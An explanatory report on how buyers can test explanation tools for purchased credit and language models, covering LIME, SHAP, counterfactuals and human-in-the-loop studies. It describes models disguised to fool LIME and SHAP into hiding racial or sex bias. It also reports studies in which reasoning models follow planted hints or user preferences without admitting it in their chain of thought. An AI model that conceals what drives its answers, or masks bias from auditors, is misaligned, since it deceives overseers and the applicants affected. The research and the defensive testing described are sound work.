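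According to the ICO's *Annexe 3*, it is still unclear how to define the neighbourhood properly, and small changes in its scale can produce very different explanations. A lender with query access can run LIME at half and double the vendor's scale to see whether the leading features stay the same. It should also require a measure of fit with every explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues note that the software can use the variations it generates to estimate how faithful the simple formula is, and can show the user the result.

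LIME's inventors later proposed anchors, a method that produces a rule instead of a list of weights. For example, the rule might be that the model almost always refuses people with two missed payments and credit use above 80%, whatever their other features. An advantage of this format is that a loan officer can see which applicants the explanation covers.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states a change in the inputs that would have changed the output. It would have distinguished the two models that SHAP could not, because it reports whether paying down the cards leads to approval. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who learns that the lender refused her because her income was £30,000 and would have offered her the loan at £45,000. If she actually earns £45,000,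 she also learns that her file contains an error.

To find such a statement, the software searches for an altered file *x*′ that minimises

λ (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)<sup>2</sup> + *d*(*x*, *x*′), where *d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> |*x*<sub>*k*</sub> − *x*′<sub>*k*</sub>| / MAD<sub>*k*</sub>

The target *y*′ is a score that would win approval. The first term penalises missing the target, and the software raises its weight λ until the altered file's score is close enough to *y*′. The second term, the distance *d*, penalises changes to the applicant's real file *x*. It divides the absolute change in each feature *k* by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how much it typically varies between people, and adds up the results. Using absolute rather than squared changes tends to produce explanations that alter only a few features.

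The way the software measures distance can change its advice. The earlier scorecard applicant could win approval either by cutting her credit use by 22 percentage points or by staying in her job for another eleven years. If the software counts units, it advises her to wait eleven years, because eleven is less than 22. Suppose instead that it divides each change by the MAD for that feature, which is 20 points for credit use and three years for time in the job. The distances are then 1.1 and 3.7, and it advises her to pay down her debts.

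The scaling fails if more than half of all applicants have the same value for a feature, as they may for missed payments, because the MAD is then zero and the formula divides by it. A vendor that uses this distance must have replaced the zero MAD with something else, and the lender should find out what.

Wachter and colleagues encountered the problem of scale when generating counterfactuals for a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades. One student had a previous grade average of 2.7 and an entrance-test score of 18.3. To reach an average prediction, the software proposed a grade average of 8.4 and a test score of 20.6 when it used an unscaled distance. With the scaled distance, it left the grade average unchanged and proposed a test score of 34.9. For black students, the counterfactuals also changed their race to white. This is useless as advice, but it showed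 that the network's predictions depended on race, which a validator would want to know.

Someone also has to decide which features count as changeable. Age and past defaults clearly do not, while income is debatable. The ICO advises organisations to check that the inputs include changeable features, because otherwise there is nothing useful to suggest. Changing one feature may also change others. An applicant who moves to a better-paid job resets her years in the job to zero, but the basic method does not account for this because it treats features as independent. Wachter and colleagues accept this limitation because causal models are hard to build and because independence is a reasonable assumption when the aim is to find errors in a file. They recommend offering several different counterfactuals, since the smallest change may not be the most helpful.

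The lender can produce counterfactuals just by querying the model, although software that can read a neural network's weights finds them faster. If the vendor produces them, it should give the lender two or three options for each refusal, the list of changeable features, the distance measure used, and confirmation that it ran each altered file through the real model. It should also label each option with the model version, because an update could make the advice wrong.

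### Partial dependence and accumulated local effects plots

Before buying, a validator will want to know how the model treats each feature across all applicants. A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes as one feature changes. To compute the point for ten years in the job, the software sets every applicant's time in the job to ten years, leaves their other features alone, and averages the predictions:

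PD(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *f*(*x*, other features of applicant *i*)

Here *n* is the number of applicants. A problem arises at thirty years in the job, because the software also assigns that value to applicants aged 22. The training data includes no such people, so the model's predictions for them may be very inaccurate, but they still count towards the average.

*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) plots to avoid this. The software divides the feature's range into intervals. For each applicant with between four and five years in the job, it runs the model once with four years and once with five, then averages the differences across those applicants. The inputs therefore stay close to each applicant's real values. The software does the same for every other interval and keeps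 a running total of the averages from the lowest interval to the highest.

Apley tested partial dependence plots and accumulated local effects (ALE) plots on simulated data with two strongly correlated features, training a neural network on each of 50 separate samples. The ALE plots came close to the true effects every time, while many of the partial dependence plots were too inaccurate to be useful. Apley designed the simulation to expose this weakness, so it does not show how often partial dependence fails on real loans. However, features such as age, income and time in the job are correlated in almost any loan book.

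ALE plots also need fewer queries, which matters if the vendor charges for each one. For a census dataset of 30,162 people that Apley used, a 50-point curve takes about 1.5 million queries as a partial dependence plot and about 60,000 as an ALE plot. However, the user has to choose the intervals for an ALE plot. The ICO warns that estimates become unstable if the intervals are too narrow and lose detail if they are too wide.

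A partial dependence curve is an average, so it can also hide opposite effects. If a longer loan term lowers the predicted risk for well-paid applicants and raises it for others, the curve may be flat. Individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots have a separate curve for each applicant, so they would show the split.

Many vendors also report feature importance. One common version shuffles a feature's values among the applicants and measures how much the model's errors increase. The lender needs to know which borrowers repaid to run this test, and the result doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers risk. The lender should ask for both the plots and the importance scores to be computed on its own applicants, and for the plots to mark the ranges that contain few of those applicants.

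### Surrogate models, similar past cases and heat maps

A surrogate is a simple model, often a small decision tree, trained to imitate a complex one. The software runs the complex model on many applicants and fits the tree to its predictions rather than to repayment records. The lender can read the tree as a rough global summary of the complex model. If the licence permits, the lender can build the tree using only queries, but the vendor may object because a good enough surrogate is in effect a copy of the product. The ICO's *Annexe 4* lists work on surrogates that calls the technique "model extraction".

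The ICO recommends R<sup>2</sup> as a measure of how well the surrogate imitates the original. It equals 1 if the surrogate matches every score, and 0 if it does no better than predicting the average score for everyone. Even with an R<sup>2</sup> of 0.9, the two models can disagree about applicants near the cut-off. The vendor should therefore also report how often they reach the same decision there, using applicants it did not use to train the surrogate. If they agree 95% of the time, about one refusal in twenty has an explanation from a surrogate that would have approved the loan.

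A vendor can also show similar past cases to help a loan officer judge whether a prediction is plausible. For example, the software finds the ten earlier borrowers whose features are closest to the applicant's and shows whether each one defaulted. If the model predicts a 60% risk of default and only one of the ten defaulted, the officer has a reason to review the prediction, though ten cases are too few to prove the model wrong. The lender can make this comparison with its own records.

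Similarity depends on the choice of distance here too, and the model may treat applicants differently even when the lender considers them similar. Unless the model itself predicts from similar cases, as k-nearest neighbour does, the comparison doesn't explain how it reached its score. A vendor with access to a random forest could instead pick the past borrowers who most often land in the same leaves as the applicant, which is closer to how the model groups people. It is useful to request the nearest approved applicant as well as the nearest refused one, because the approved applicant is a counterfactual with a combination of features that a real person has had, though the lender can't show her file to anyone else.

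For models that read images, such as medical scans, vendors usually supply heat maps of the parts of the image that most influenced the output. Some methods trace influence back through the layers of a neural network and need its weights. LIME can produce a similar map using only queries to the model, by greying out patches of the image and measuring how the prediction changes. A heat map may show that the model used the lung and not a label in the corner of the scan, but it does not show how the model used the lung to reach its prediction.

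### Matching the method to the reader

The ICO recommends combining explanations of how the model works and what role each feature plays with counterfactuals for individual cases. In the table, "caseworker" means anyone who acts on the output, such as a loan officer. The last column assumes that the buyer can send test queries and set their features.

| Method | Validator | Caseworker | Affected person | What the buyer can run without the vendor's help |
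|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Finds features with suspicious influence | Helps to spot a wrong or unusual input | Shows what counted most, but not what to change | Kernel SHAP, with a sample of applicants; Tree SHAP only if it has the trees |
| LIME | Useful if repeated over several ranges | Useful if it shows the measure of fit | Little use without interpretation | All of it |
| Counterfactual explanation | Tests whether a sensitive feature can change a decision | Supports advice to the applicant | The most useful method, if the changes are realistic | All of it, though more slowly than with the model's weights |
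| Partial dependence and ALE plots | The best check that risk moves in a sensible direction | Useful in training | Little use | All of it, with its own applicants' files |
| Surrogate model | A quick overview, if fidelity is high | A rough guide, unsafe for explaining one refusal | Unsuitable | All of it, if the licence permits |
| Similar past cases | Can reveal inconsistent treatment | A useful second opinion | Limited by other people's privacy | Comparisons based on features; the model's own measure of similarity needs its internals |
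| Heat map (images) | Can expose reliance on irrelevant parts of an image | Shows where to look | Little use without an expert | Versions that cover up parts of the image |

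## Whether post-hoc explanations are accurate and help people decide

All of these methods produce an explanation for any model, whether or not the explanation is right. A lender that uses an explanation to justify refusals needs it to have high fidelity. The explanation should also be stable (much the same when nothing relevant has changed), broadly agree with the results of other sound methods, and be hard to manipulate. Most experiments on these properties date from 2019 to 2023. In 2025 and 2026, researchers explained some of the failures found in those experiments and examined whether an explanation can ever prove that a decision was wrong, but they did not overturn the earlier results.

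### Fidelity of the tools that vendors sell

The closest test of what a lender might buy is *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), from Stanford University and FinRegLab, a US non-profit research organisation. The researchers evaluated tools from seven companies (Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI) and open-source tools. They used US credit bureau records to train models that predict credit-card default. The simplest was a logistic regression with 44 features, and the most complex were boosted trees and a neural network with 652. Funders included JPMorgan Chase and the Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth.

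For one task, the researchers chose 3,000 applicants with a predicted risk of default above 10%, the cutoff they used for approval. Five of the companies used their tools to identify the four features that contributed most to each refusal. The researchers also ran four open-source tools, giving nine sets of answers in total.

Nobody knew the true reasons for the refusals, so the researchers compared the four features each tool named with four picked at random. First, they looked for other applicants who closely matched the refused applicant on the four features. If those features explain the refusal, the model should refuse most of these applicants too. The researchers then changed the four features in the refused applicant's favour and measured how far her predicted risk fell. The table gives average results for the complex models.

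| How the four features were chosen | Lookalikes the model approved | Change in predicted risk | Refused applicants who then won approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest values that raised the risk (four tools) | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| LIME (three tools) | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 0 points | 2% |

The four SHAP tools in the table did far better than chance. They also did better than a harder baseline made up of the features most closely correlated with the ones they identified. LIME was barely better than chance.

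The other two tools also used SHAP, but they ranked features by the size of their effect and ignored its direction. If a long credit history lowered an applicant's risk by six points and missed payments raised it by five, such a tool would list her long credit history as the main reason for refusing her. With these two tools, the model approved up to 24% of the lookalikes. A lender can rule out this fault by asking the vendor whether its tool accounts for the direction of each effect.

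LIME did much better on the logistic regression. Improving the features it identified cut the predicted risk by 12 points on average, compared with 5 for all the SHAP tools together. Blattner and colleagues suggest this is because LIME relies on a linear approximation. However, a lender with a logistic regression has the least need for a post-hoc explanation.

Changing the four features identified by even the best tool got only 15% of refused applicants approved by a complex model. Such a model uses several hundred features, each with a small effect, and related features usually have to change together to make a real difference. The researchers measured usability by asking companies to find each applicant a realistic way to get approved within a year. For the complex models, the proposed changes were often not enough for approval unless they were very numerous or implausibly large. A lender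 can therefore give an applicant four accurate reasons for a refusal and still be unable to tell her how to get the loan.

The study also found that the explanations were of little use in reducing discrimination. Some companies recommended dropping the few features that contributed most to differences between racial groups. This did not make the models significantly fairer and made them much less accurate. Automated searches for fairer models worked better.

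Blattner and colleagues reported these results by type of method, so a buyer cannot look up how a particular company's tool performed. The models in the study had also gone through less testing and revision than the models a lender actually uses. The tests are probably the most useful part of the study for a buyer, because a lender can repeat them on its own applicants.

### Stability

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) showed how much explanations can change when the model changes. They trained a linear regression and a random forest on the same diabetes data. The models agreed on 94% of predictions, but even when they agreed on a patient, SHAP could give quite different explanations for the two models. On a German credit dataset, the researchers generated counterfactual explanations for a boosted-tree model's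 decision about a typical applicant. Fewer than half also worked for a logistic regression that had reached the same decision.

These differences are not necessarily errors, because faithful explanations of two models should differ if the models reach the same decision in different ways. A vendor's update can therefore make earlier advice to applicants wrong even if every decision stays the same.

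Bordt and colleagues also trained a classifier to diagnose breast cancer with 96% accuracy, then trained the same type of classifier on randomly assigned diagnoses. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart. SHAP may have described both classifiers correctly, but a validator could not have told from the explanations which one could diagnose cancer.

*Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) proves that poor calibration on altered inputs can directly distort the explanation of an individual prediction. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the people it scores at 30% go on to default. SHAP and LIME run the model on altered versions of an applicant's file, and a model that is well calibrated for real applicants may be badly calibrated for these altered files. A vendor that reports good calibration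 on real borrowers has therefore not shown that its explanations are sound.

A change in the applicants can also expose errors in an explanation. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves that no single simplified explanation of a complex model can remain faithful for every population. Suppose a surrogate tree imitates a credit model well except for self-employed people, who make up 2% of applicants. If a recession raises their share to 15%, the surrogate becomes much less accurate overall, even though the credit model hasn't changed. The paper recommends using a collection of explanations instead of one.

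### Disagreement between methods

A lender that follows this advice will often find that the explanations conflict. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial firms. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method to explain a prediction, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed.

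The researchers turned these complaints into measures. The simplest is feature agreement, the share of the top *k* features that two methods have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared features that are in the same position on both lists. Suppose one tool lists missed payments, credit use and income, in that order, and another lists credit use, missed payments and years in the job. Their feature agreement is two-thirds, but their rank agreement is zero. Sign agreement counts the shared features that either raise the score in both explanations or lower it in both. This is probably the most important measure for a lender, because a feature that lowered the applicant's risk cannot be a reason for refusal.

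Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods to a range of models, including a neural network that classified criminal defendants as high or low risk from seven features. In 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, the two methods tended to rank the features in opposite orders for several defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German credit data with 20 features. It was severe for a model that classified news articles, where every word is a feature, and most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. On images, by contrast, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed on 95% of the most important regions.

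Agreement figures need to be compared with chance. Two tools that each pick five of seven features at random will share about 3.6 on average, a feature agreement of 71%, whereas two that each pick four of 652 will share almost none. In the FinRegLab results for the complex models, the four better SHAP tools shared an average of 1.8 of their four features. That is far more than chance would produce but still fewer than half, even though all four tools used versions of the same method. The LIME tools shared only 0.3.

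Much of the disagreement between the better tools was over near-duplicate features. One tool might list payments 30 days late and another payments 60 days late. When Blattner and colleagues grouped features by the kind of information they contained, the overlap between the four SHAP tools rose to 2.25 out of four. This kind of disagreement may not matter to an applicant who receives only a general reason, such as late payments, but it matters more to a validator who wants to know exactly which features the model uses.

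Agreement between two explanation tools doesn't prove that their explanations are right, since both tools can share a fault. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), whose authors include people who worked at Arthur, makes agreement between explanation methods one of the goals of training the model. If a vendor has trained a model this way, matching explanations are weaker evidence of accuracy.

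Experts have no settled way to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to 25 researchers and industry practitioners and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do. They chose Kernel SHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it. Popularity is a poor reason to trust an explanation, though this preference is consistent with the FinRegLab results.

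### A biased model that looked fair

The failures described so far are accidental, but Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) that a dishonest developer could produce them on purpose. They built models that based decisions purely on race, using two crime datasets, or purely on sex, using data on 1,000 German loan applicants. They then disguised the models so that LIME and SHAP would attribute the decisions to a harmless feature.

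LIME ranked the harmless feature first in every test case from the two crime datasets and in 91% of the German loan cases. Disguising a model from SHAP was harder. It worked in 84% of cases from one crime dataset, 100% from the other, and 85% of the loan cases. With two harmless features instead of one, the rates for the crime datasets fell to 67% and 71%. The SHAP disguise also changed some of the decisions it was meant to hide. On the loan data, the disguised model agreed with the original biased one in 80% of cases, whereas the LIME disguise left every decision unchanged.

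LIME and SHAP are both vulnerable because they run the model on artificial files, which tend to look different from real applicants' files. Changing how much extra weight LIME gave the artificial files closest to the real one did not reveal the deception. A disguise built for LIME did not work against SHAP, so a lender gains more from running a second method than from adjusting that setting. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this kind of attack.

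A lender can check for hidden discrimination more simply by comparing approval rates for men and women, without any explanation method. This would have exposed the German loan model, because the disguised models still discriminated against real people. The experiment shows that the deception is possible but gives no evidence that vendors practise it.

### When the explainer and the recipient want different things

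Post-hoc explanations may fail even without outright deception. Bordt and colleagues argue that they fail whenever the people giving and receiving them have opposed interests. Developers looking for faults in their own model want the most informative explanation they can get, whereas a bank that has refused a loan would rather give an explanation that the applicant can't use against it.

A bank explaining a loan decision can choose the explanation method, its settings and the group of people it compares the applicant with, and often no choice is objectively correct. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant in the German credit data. A bank could truthfully tell a woman that she would have got the loan with a higher income, without mentioning that she would also have got it if she were a man.

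Bordt and colleagues treat the developer and the organisation using the model as a single party because their interests usually align. But their interests can diverge when one sells the model to the other. The vendor wants to close the sale, protect its secrets and avoid liability, while the lender wants to find any faults before it pays. The vendor usually also chooses the explanation tool and its settings, so a lender watching a sales demonstration is in much the same position as the refused applicant.

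The comparison has limits. Bordt and colleagues note that people have more reason to explain themselves honestly when they expect to keep dealing with each other. A vendor that hopes to renew a five-year licence therefore has more reason to be honest with the lender than the lender has with an applicant it may deal with only once. After the sale, the vendor and the lender may also share an interest in explanations that applicants cannot challenge.

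Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query a model should ignore the supplied explanations and test the model directly. This is good advice for detecting discrimination, as Slack's disguised models show. But a lender still needs explanations, because it has to give reasons for individual refusals and cannot get them from an overall approval rate. The FinRegLab study also suggests that some explanation tools identify relevant features well when nobody is trying to cheat. The lender should therefore choose the tool's settings itself, or at least approve them before seeing the results.

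### Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

An applicant may want to challenge a refusal instead of changing her finances to suit the model. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) proved that counterfactuals, LIME and anchors can establish only that the model makes an error somewhere near her case, not that the decision about her was wrong. This holds even when the explanations are combined with correct intuitions about how a sound model should behave.

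Suppose a refused applicant learns from a counterfactual explanation that she would have got the loan with an income of £30,100 instead of £30,000. She objects that two such similar people should get the same decision. If she is right, the model has made a mistake about one of them, but the mistake may be approving the hypothetical applicant with £30,100.

LIME proves even less. Suppose it shows a loan applicant that asking for a larger loan would improve her chances, which seems backwards to her. If her intuition is correct and LIME's formula fits the model closely enough, some of the model's risk estimates for cases close to hers must be inaccurate, but the errors may be too small to change anyone's decision.

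People's intuitions can also be wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of two nearly identical applicants aged 17 and 18, whom a lender has good reason to treat differently. The three theorems do not cover SHAP, but there is little reason to expect more from it here, because its values break down whatever score the model produced, whether or not that score is right.

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. One is an error in the applicant's file, if correcting it changes the result. They recommend letting people see the data used about them and run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs. Another is relevant information the model did not take into account. In their example, a student accused of cheating produces dated drafts of her essay.

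The third is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the vendor trains 20 versions of its model that differ only in arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used to start training, and all 20 perform about equally well. Twelve refuse the applicant and eight approve her. Whichever decision is right, at least eight versions are wrong about her, so a version picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong. "Wrong" here means wrong given her features and the lender's cut-off, since nobody can know whether she would have repaid. If all 20 had refused her, she would have much weaker grounds for complaint.

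This last check requires retraining the model, so the lender cannot run it with queries alone. It could ask the vendor to report how many of the alternative versions would have decided differently for each applicant near the cut-off. That number would be more useful than another feature attribution to a refused applicant who believes the model is wrong about her.

### Whether explanations improve people's decisions

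Even an accurate explanation may not help a loan officer. There is little experimental evidence that it will show her when to overrule the model, which is the main benefit people hope for.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments with 3,800 people, many of whom estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Some participants saw how the model calculated its prediction, while others saw only the result. Those who saw the workings of a model with few features were better at anticipating its predictions, but they did not follow them more closely. People who saw a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. Inaccurate explanations can't account for this, because the models were simple and participants saw their real workings. The researchers suspected information overload.

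In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues studied people working with an AI system about as accurate as they were. The tasks included judging whether reviews were positive and answering questions from a law school admission test. People and AI together did better than either alone, but adding explanations did not improve the results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

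Bansal and colleagues point out that in earlier studies where explanations improved decisions, the AI was more accurate than the people. Suppose a model is right about 90% of borrowers and a loan officer about 70%. Even a bad explanation will improve her results on average if it persuades her to defer to the model more often. The lender could get the same improvement by telling her to follow the model. If she and the model are each right about 80% of the time, deferring more often won't help unless she can tell which of them is right.

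A larger review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, and the AI's explanations made no significant difference. The experiments covered very different tasks, so a well-designed explanation could still help in a particular job.

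Training might help, but even technical staff struggle with explanation tools. Krishna and colleagues cite research by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists did not understand these tools well enough to use them effectively to find faults in models. People whose applications are refused are in a weaker position. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) reports Grote and Paulo's view that interpreting algorithmic explanations correctly takes statistical literacy and knowledge of the field, which lay people cannot be assumed to have.

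The evidence is better for using explanations to find faults before a model goes into service. Bordt and colleagues, who are otherwise very critical of post-hoc explanations, accept that they are useful for debugging, where everyone involved wants to find the faults. A validator can follow up a strange explanation by testing the model, which a loan officer with a few minutes for each file cannot do.

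### Tests for a vendor's explanation tool

A lender can run most of the following tests during a trial period, using its own applicants' files. It should set the pass marks in advance and not tell the vendor which files it will use.

1. Try the tool on a model with known reasons. If the vendor's software accepts other models, the lender can load a three-feature scorecard and calculate each feature's contribution by hand. A tool that gets these wrong will not do better on 800 trees.

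2. Compare its reasons with random ones. For each refusal, the lender finds an applicant who closely matches on the four named features and checks whether the model refused that person too. It then repeats the search with four random features. A hundred refusals are enough to tell a 4% approval rate among the lookalikes from a 33% rate, though not to rank two good tools.

3. Improve the named features and run the model again. The predicted risk should fall by more than it does when the lender improves four closely correlated features. It should be suspicious if any named reason turns out to have lowered the applicant's risk.

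4. Repeat the explanation. The lender runs the same file several times, then changes income by £1 and runs it again. If the main reasons change while the score does not, the tool may be using too small a sample. The lender should repeat this test, and the two before it, after every model update.

5. Run a second method. A lender with query access can compare the vendor's output with its own Kernel SHAP and LIME results, grouping near-duplicate features and allowing for chance agreement. If the reasons conflict, it should change the disputed features and see how the score responds.

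6. Look for discrimination without using the tool. The lender compares approval and error rates between groups of real applicants. If it does not hold data on race, it may be able to estimate it, as the FinRegLab researchers did from surnames and locations, but it should first check that local law allows this.

7. Test the loan officers as well. The lender gives them files of past borrowers whose outcomes it knows, including several that the model got badly wrong, and shows the explanations to a random half of the officers. It then counts how many of the model's mistakes each group catches and how many correct predictions each group overturns. The files can include only people who received loans, because refused applicants have no repayment record. If the officers with explanations simply agree with the model more often, the tool is not helping them to catch its mistakes.

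## What can be explained about a purchased language model

Unlike the lender's credit-risk model, which needs a fixed list of features, an LLM takes almost any text. It can also give reasons for its answer in fluent English, but it generates them like any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that they describe how it reached the answer. These reasons can still make an LLM look easier to explain than a scorecard.

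### Why LLMs get the lowest grade

An LLM has far too many weights for a validator to read. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight LLMs, whose weights anyone can download, with between 4 billion and 1.6 trillion weights each. Most of the best-known LLMs also have secret weights. The buyer sends text to the developer's computers and gets text back, so the model is closed as well as opaque.

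An LLM can give different outputs for the same input because it usually picks each token partly at random. If it recommends an applicant for interview in 60% of runs, two runs on the same CV will disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). The developers of the leading closed models do not publish their training data, so a buyer cannot check what the data contains or whether it includes the buyer's test cases.

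The model may also change soon after the buyer has tested it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. By November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page listed the model as "legacy", with retirement possible from June 2027. OpenAI offers dated snapshots, which its *gpt 5.5* page describes as a way to keep performance and behaviour consistent. A buyer should insist on a snapshot where it can, and plan to repeat its tests when the developer retires that snapshot.

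Many products also involve more than one company. Developers can build on Claude Fable 5.2 directly or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. A firm that sells CV-screening software may therefore know little more about the underlying LLM than its customers do. It does know the settings, the documents it adds and the prompt, which contains the standing instructions it sends with every CV. The prompt is probably the most useful of these to request, because it is in plain language. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that regulators who can't see the whole chain of suppliers may be unable to judge how explainable a model is, and the same is true of buyers.

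### What buyers can get in late 2026

Any LLM will state reasons for an answer on request. If a CV-screening product asks the model for "interview" or "reject" first and reasons second, the reasons cannot have influenced the decision, because the model had already produced it. If the product asks for the reasons first, they can influence the decision, but so can everything else in the CV.

Many recent LLMs are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The leading vendors do not let buyers read it in full. Anthropic's developer page *Thinking* says that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Buyers can request a summary written by a different model, but newer Claude models omit it by default. OpenAI also hides the raw text and supplies a summary only on request. Both companies can return an encrypted copy of the reasoning for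 use in later requests, so a buyer may hold the full record of a decision without being able to read it. Google's *Gemini が考えています*, a Japanese guide for developers, says that Gemini returns only the final output unless the buyer turns on summaries. Buyers who want the full text can use an open-weight model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, and the company's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to obtain it.

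Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer may not work. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports results on 100 test items designed to draw out a model's reasoning. GPT-5 gave the answer but withheld the reasoning on 99 of them, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so on none. Anthropic now warns that several of its newer models may also refuse such requests. Reasoning summaries can fail too. In 2026, one type of OpenAI summary came back empty on several models, as a reply in the forum thread *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27* confirmed. A buyer that relies on summaries for its records should check that they contain text.

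Citations are easier to verify. The buyer can tell the model to quote the line of the CV behind each claim, and ordinary software can check that the line exists. This catches invented qualifications, but a real quotation may still have had no effect on the decision. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) found that references were easier to verify when the model was set to reason for longer.

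Token probabilities would show how close a decision was. If "interview" had a probability of 52% and "reject" 48%, the applicant would be a borderline case. But OpenAI's interface rejects requests for these probabilities from reasoning models, according to an error message quoted in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a Google customer reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash return no probabilities, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did. The probabilities would be less informative for a reasoning model anyway, because it has often reached its answer in the chain of thought, before the final word. Running the same CV twenty times and counting how often each decision occurs is a better measure.

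An agent is an LLM that carries out a task in several steps, using tools to search files or send messages. The software around the model runs many of these steps, so it can log every request and every document returned. This log is strong evidence of what the agent did and which documents it received, but it doesn't show how each document affected the result.

Developers also publish results from their own tests in documentation often called a system card. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports that the models performed much like earlier ones on prompts about bias. It also reports weaker responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm, which Anthropic largely dealt with by changing the instructions in its own Claude app. A product built directly on the model does not automatically include those instructions. These general tests can help a buyer choose between LLMs, but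 they do not replace testing the product itself.

| What to ask for | What it can prove | Availability in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons | Little alone, but they give the buyer claims to test | Any LLM |
| Chain of thought | That a factor came up, if the text mentions it | Summaries from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI; full text from open-weight reasoning models |
| Citations | That the source contains the passage | Any LLM can quote a document, and the buyer can check the quotation |
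| Token probabilities | How close the decision was | Not from OpenAI's reasoning models; reportedly not from newer Gemini models |
| Repeated runs with one fact changed | That the fact affects the output | Wherever the buyer can send test inputs |
| Agent logs | What the agent did and which documents it received | From whoever runs the software around the model |
| System documentation | Results on the developer's own tests | Published by the leading developers |

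### Whether the written reasoning reflects what drove the answer

A chain of thought is faithful if it reports the factors that influenced the answer. Researchers usually test this by planting a hint. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, multiple-choice questions with and without one of six types of hint, such as an expert's opinion or an apparent answer key. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude mentioned it in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought also tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so the detail in an explanation is not evidence that it is faithful.

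Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 70% of them. The rate ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not reliably better. These rates are much higher than those from 2025, perhaps mostly because the method differed. DeepSeek-R1, which was in both tests, rose from 39% to 75%, but Young used more explicit hints and a broader standard for acknowledgement, and the version of the model may also have changed. Scoring the same responses a second way raised the overall rate from 70% to 83%.

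The models acknowledged a hint from a supposedly stolen answer key 79% of the time, but a hint from a professor's opinion only 54% of the time and one from a claim about their own earlier answer 36%. This is a bad sign for workplace uses, where a manager's opinion or a previous decision is a more likely influence than a stolen answer key.

Young also searched for words connected with the hint and found them in about 87% of the chains of thought but only 29% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, though the answer to a multiple-choice question may be too short to include it. Either way, a buyer that sees only the final answer will miss most of these influences.

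Agents may be harder to check. Gema and colleagues gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, and looked for answers that followed those preferences. They then checked whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter test than whether it mentioned the preference. All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the information came from a tool than when the same text was in the user's message. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help.

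The share of all answers that follow a preference without recording it is

share that follow it × (1 − share of those that record it)

A screening agent that reads a hiring manager's emails could pick up a preference for younger staff. If half of the agent's answers follow this preference and its chain of thought mentions it in 40% of those, then 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of all its answers follow the preference with no mention of it in the chain of thought.

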